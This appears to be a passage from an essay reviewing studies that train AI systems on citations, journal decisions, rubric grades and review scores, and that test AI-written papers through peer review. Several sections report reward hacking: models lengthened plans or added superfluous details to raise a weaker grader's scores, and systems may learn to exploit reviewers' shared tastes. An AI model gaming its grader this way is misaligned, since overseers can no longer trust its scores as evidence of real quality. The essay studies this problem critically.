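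In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts, with citations as the only training signal. They used 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one had many more citations. Their best judge was right about 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, a difference within the margin of error. Training helped smaller models much more, raising one from 58.1% to 77.3%.

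The same judge picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs from ICLR. That is far above the 73% ceiling for random pairs and single reviewers. Review scores and citations correlate too weakly to allow such accuracy on random pairs, so these pairs probably had wide gaps in their scores. The judge's earlier training data may also have included some of the older papers, or discussion of them, and the underlying model already scored 76.8% before this training.

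Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes ideas. For each existing paper, the model proposed several follow-up projects, the judge compared every pair of them, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's idea to the original model's for 81.5% of 200 papers.

As a control, the team trained the idea model with an ordinary language model as the judge, and the resulting model won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore came from training on a language model's judgments, and citations added 8.5 points. No human expert confirmed the gain, and nobody carried out the ideas. The three models on the panel may favor the same kinds of ideas as the language model that supplied the reward. Bao and colleagues' survey gives some reason to worry, because AI judges' ratings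 of ideas correlated only weakly with scientists' ratings.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on journals' publication decisions instead of citations, which they argued accumulate over years and depend on the journal's prestige. They reduced each published article to a short pitch with its question and theory, removing the methods, the results and the journal's name. The models then had to predict which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

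In management, they compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The best model placed 59.2% of 120 pitches correctly, while the experts' majority vote, not counting ties, placed 41.6% correctly. The margin of error on the model's figure is about nine points, so the model was clearly better at this task.

The model's advantage over the experts is good evidence that journals' choices follow patterns visible in a pitch, whether those patterns reflect merit or fashion. It doesn't show that the model judges research better than editors do. Editors normally see the methods and results, which can decide a paper's fate, and each pitch had only about three expert ratings, while the model had learned from 4,479 examples of this exact task. The study compared the model with the experts, but nobody asked them whether its verdicts were right.

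### A gain that experts confirmed

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used expert judgment less directly. Language models read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan to reach it. A model then wrote plans for the goals without seeing the requirements. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan by how many requirements it met, and the grades served as the reward. The grader only had to check whether a plan covered specific points, which is easier than deciding whether the research is important.

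Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the model's plans from before and after the training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, and the group spent 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
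| Would lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Tests its hypotheses soundly | 72.5% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Is feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Experts rated the trained model's plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's plans. This is the best evidence that training on judgments of research can produce plans that people find better. However, the experts did not carry out the plans, and they compared the trained model only with its untrained version.

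In early training tests, plans became much longer, because a longer plan is likely to cover more requirements and language models tend to favour length when they grade. Goel and colleagues then limited plans to 750 words. Later, the grader's scores rose throughout training, but a stronger model's scores stopped rising after about 120 steps. The plans had started to include superfluous details that seemed to raise the weaker grader's scores. The team used the version from step 100, but experts still judged its plans more complicated and less feasible than before training. The grader was poor at judging cost and effort, so the reward could not teach the model to keep plans simple.

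### Ranking papers and ranking edits

A model can rank finished papers well and still be a poor guide to improving one of them. Yang and Wang tested this in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, a November 2026 preprint, using two of the acceptance predictors that Konan and colleagues had released. Both predictors started from the same language model, but one was trained on ICLR papers and the other on papers from several conferences. On 198 ICLR papers, their rankings correlated at 0.603, about the same as the correlation between two NeurIPS committees' average scores.

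Yang and Wang then had a language model rewrite single paragraphs to make them more convincing to reviewers without changing any facts, numbers or claims. Automatic checks threw out rewrites that changed the content, leaving 3,321, about 17 per paper. For each paper, they ranked the rewrites by how much they raised each predictor's score. The two predictors' rankings correlated at only 0.047. A simple classifier based on word counts and document features ranked whole papers much as one of the predictors did, but its rankings of the rewrites showed no detectable agreement with either predictor's.

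Part of the explanation is that the rewrites barely changed the predictors' scores. On average, a rewrite changed a score by 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space changed it about half as much. A perfect judge of research would ignore rewrites that don't change the science, so disagreement over them isn't a serious fault by itself. No human panel rated the rewrites, so the experiment can't show whether either predictor was right about them.

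They also tested whether the predictors' scores depend on the science itself. They deleted the paragraphs reporting a result that supported one of the paper's claims and, separately, a similar amount of background text. The scores showed no detectable difference between the two deletions. That would be alarming if it held up, but the evidence is weak. Six of the 20 result deletions checked by hand had left the paper incoherent, and with 93 papers the test could have missed an effect as large as that of a typical rewrite.

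Larger changes produce a similar but milder pattern. Yang and Wang cite a study in which two AI reviewers' scores for original papers correlated at 0.804, but their estimates of how much whole-paper revisions had helped correlated at between 0.085 and 0.415. A system in training mostly needs to know which changes to make, but acceptance decisions show only which of two papers a committee preferred and include no examples of the same paper with and without a particular change.

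### Acceptance as a test of AI-written papers

Developers have also used peer review to test their systems. AI Scientist-v2, a successor to The AI Scientist, wrote three papers that its developers submitted to an ICLR workshop in 2025, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance. Workshops are side events that usually accept a larger share of papers than the main conference. Even if each paper had only an independent one-in-four chance of scoring that high, at least one of the three would do so 58% of the time.

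Agents4Science, a conference held the same year, required AI systems to be the main authors and used AI reviewers as well as human ones. Acceptance therefore depended partly on reviewers that may share the AI authors' habits. Baumann and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.48 between AI reviewers' scores in an earlier study, close to the 0.49 they found.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) chose judges who knew the subject better. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the original authors judged the papers the agents wrote. They rejected both. Two rejections are too few to estimate a success rate, since a system with a 50% chance of acceptance on each paper would have both rejected 25% of the time. But the judges had worked on the same questions and could compare the agents' answers with their own, which ordinary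 reviewers can't do. However, authors may favour their own approach, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey preferred ideas that resembled theirs.

A single acceptance means little unless the developers also report how many papers they submitted. In the data from Beygelzimer and colleagues, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. If each AI paper has that chance and the decisions are independent, ten submissions yield at least one acceptance with probability 1 − 0.851¹⁰, or 80%. The 14.9% average includes many borderline papers, so weaker papers may have a lower chance. At 5%, the simulated figure for papers in the bottom half of submissions, ten submissions would still yield at least one acceptance 40% of the time.

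An acceptance rate is more informative, but measuring one takes many papers. An 80% chance of distinguishing a system with a 25% acceptance rate from one with a 15% rate would require about 110 submissions and over 300 reviews by volunteers. It would take less effort to send fewer papers to more reviewers each, mixed with human papers so that reviewers couldn't tell which were which. The average score from ten reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.28, would have a reliability of 0.80.

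Developers should also report how many papers the system wrote for each one they submitted. Picking the best of 16 papers is reasonable, but the result then depends on the selection as well as the system. Training a system to raise its predicted review scores creates a more serious problem. Its acceptance rate can then rise because it has learned reviewers' shared tastes, and peer review is no longer an independent test of its research.

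### Whether expert judgment is a good enough teacher

Gong and colleagues argue that although individual reviewers hardly agree, the noise averages out, so a field's decisions over decades sort work consistently and a model can learn the pattern. The arithmetic supports this if reviewers' errors are independent. In that case, noise raises the amount of data needed by a manageable factor of 4.5, and even one reviewer's opinion gives over half of the gain from perfect selection. Goel and colleagues provide some practical support. Training against a grader led to plans that experts preferred, even though a panel of models stronger than that grader agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus about individual plans (a kappa of 0.30).

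This argument is strongest for sorting completed work. Konan and colleagues' model was most accurate when it was most confident, and so were Gong and colleagues' models. A journal could use such a model to find the easy cases and leave the rest to people. But consistent sorting isn't evidence of merit, since a field can be consistently wrong about a kind of work.

The opposing argument is that AI systems trained on reviewers' judgments will learn to exploit the errors reviewers share. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the rewrites that raised AI reviewers' scores also increased the papers' average similarity to one another by 6.5%. Bao and colleagues simulated a field in which many studies rely on AI, and found that the extra studies reduce random error but share a bias that adding more studies cannot remove. Similarly, Yang and Wang cite earlier research finding that combining several reward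 models reduces this kind of exploitation without eliminating it.

The disagreement depends on how strongly a system is trained to raise its score. In the best-of-16 example, choosing by a prejudiced score still improved merit because the selection was limited to existing papers. Training changes what the system produces. If adding a fashionable topic is easier than running a better experiment, and both raise the score equally, the system will mostly learn to add fashionable topics. A little training can therefore help while a lot does harm, which is roughly what Goel and colleagues saw. Statistics on reviewers' agreement cannot predict where the harm begins. Goel and colleagues found that point by checking against a stronger grader, but they note that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use and would need human experts.

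A third proposal is to avoid the problem by rewarding research only when it passes a check, such as a formal proof, a replication or a set of software tests. Gong and colleagues observe that AI has advanced fastest in fields with such checks. A proof checker doesn't rely on taste, which an AI system could learn to exploit, and a replication can catch errors that reviewers miss, so checks could replace one of the least reliable parts of review.

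Checks cover only part of what reviewers do, though. A replication can show that a result is true, but not that it is important. Konan and colleagues point out that many kinds of contribution have no benchmark, and that researchers disagree about which benchmarks matter. Goel and colleagues argue that in medicine, testing each plan a half-trained system proposes would be slow, wasteful and sometimes unethical. Rewarding a system only for checkable results could also train it to choose questions that are easy to check.

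Expert judgment is probably most promising for training on questions that checks can't answer, if the training is modest and experts who played no part in it regularly judge the results. The evidence for this is thin. Goel and colleagues asked experts about only one version of their model, after deciding when to stop training. A more decisive experiment would train a system on review scores well past that point, then have independent experts judge its work at several stages and try to replicate some of it. That would show whether the work's merit rises with the scores, and when it stops rising.
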